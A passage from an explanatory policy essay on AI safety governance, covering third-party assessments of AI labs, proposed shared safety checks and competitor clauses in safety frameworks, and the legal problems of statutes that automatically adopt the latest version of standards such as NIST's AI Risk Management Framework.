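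Outside assessors who work with several companies could see more. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. It could in principle run the same test at both companies and publish only whether each passed, so neither would have to reveal its secrets to the other.

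The companies would first have to agree on the test. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan OpenAI published on 30 November that would require developers to show that their safeguards were adequate before building models beyond agreed limits. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not specified the limit or the evidence needed to pass. Anthropic thinks third parties should probably decide whether a developer's safety argument is adequate, because developers may have very different ideas of what counts as good risk assessment.

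Companies have a reason to want such clauses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that fixed standards are clear and consistent but could handicap a developer if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. But the clauses could also let all the other developers weaken their safeguards because one careless developer did. OpenAI's condition about overall risk limits this, but each company would assess only its own change. If five companies each added 1% to the overall risk and considered that too little to matter, the total would rise by about 5%.

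Both clauses may soon matter in practice. Anthropic has announced that it met its threshold for automated research, based on models it expects to build, so it may soon have to decide whether it has a clear lead. OpenAI told reporters in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was still using the existing version on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* placed a model in the highest category for cybersecurity risk for the first time. On 28 September it was still working on a framework for its new safety documentation, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The rewrite could change or remove the competitor clause.

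### References that update themselves

A decision that a framework is strict enough can become outdated when the framework changes. Under a law that refers to the "latest version" of a framework, as Colorado's does, each revision applies without a new vote.

Critics object that this hands lawmaking power to people whom voters did not elect as legislators. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court accepted a version of this objection in *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2017). State law required doctors to rate injured workers' impairments using the most recent edition of a guide from the American Medical Association, a private body. The guide was in its fourth edition when the legislature passed the law. A doctor later used the sixth edition to rate Mary Ann Protz's impairment at 10%, below the 50% she needed to remain classified as totally disabled. The court struck down the provision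 because the legislature had given the association power over the rules without adequate standards or safeguards. In 2018 the legislature passed a replacement that named the sixth edition.

Defenders of automatic updates reply that the legislature has already made the main policy choice and can repeal the reference at any time. The outside body also usually revises its document for reasons unrelated to the statute. Defenders can add that a fixed reference goes out of date.

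Having an agency approve each new edition addresses much of the constitutional objection. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy program in which a private company prepares financial estimates, because the federal regulator keeps the final decision. Federal rules on incorporation by reference are stricter, limiting each reference to the edition the government has approved, so a later edition needs a new approval.

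State constitutions differ, so the Pennsylvania ruling doesn't settle what other states can do. The argument about private power applies better to ISO/IEC 42001 than to NIST's framework, because NIST is a federal agency. A state that adopts NIST's future versions gives federal officials influence over its law. Colorado's clause was also milder than Pennsylvania's, because companies could choose another framework. But a change in NIST's framework could still have affected rejected loan applicants, who had no say in which framework the lender used.

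California's AB 1405 refers more loosely to standards that can change over time. Auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards" where appropriate ones exist, but the statute doesn't name an edition or a body that decides which standards qualify. The agency could use its power to adopt regulations to settle which ones do.

The White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to diversity and some other subjects from its AI Risk Management Framework. More than 16 months later, NIST is still working on the revision, and version 1.0 remains the published text.

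The effect will depend on what NIST removes. Under one Govern category, organizations should prioritize workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when they manage AI risks. NIST could delete that category and leave its separate guidance on testing systems for harmful bias unchanged. If it only deleted recommendations, any company that followed all of version 1.0 would also follow the new version, but not necessarily the reverse. A company could then drop the deleted practices and keep its legal protection if the statute cited the latest version, but not if it cited version 1.0.
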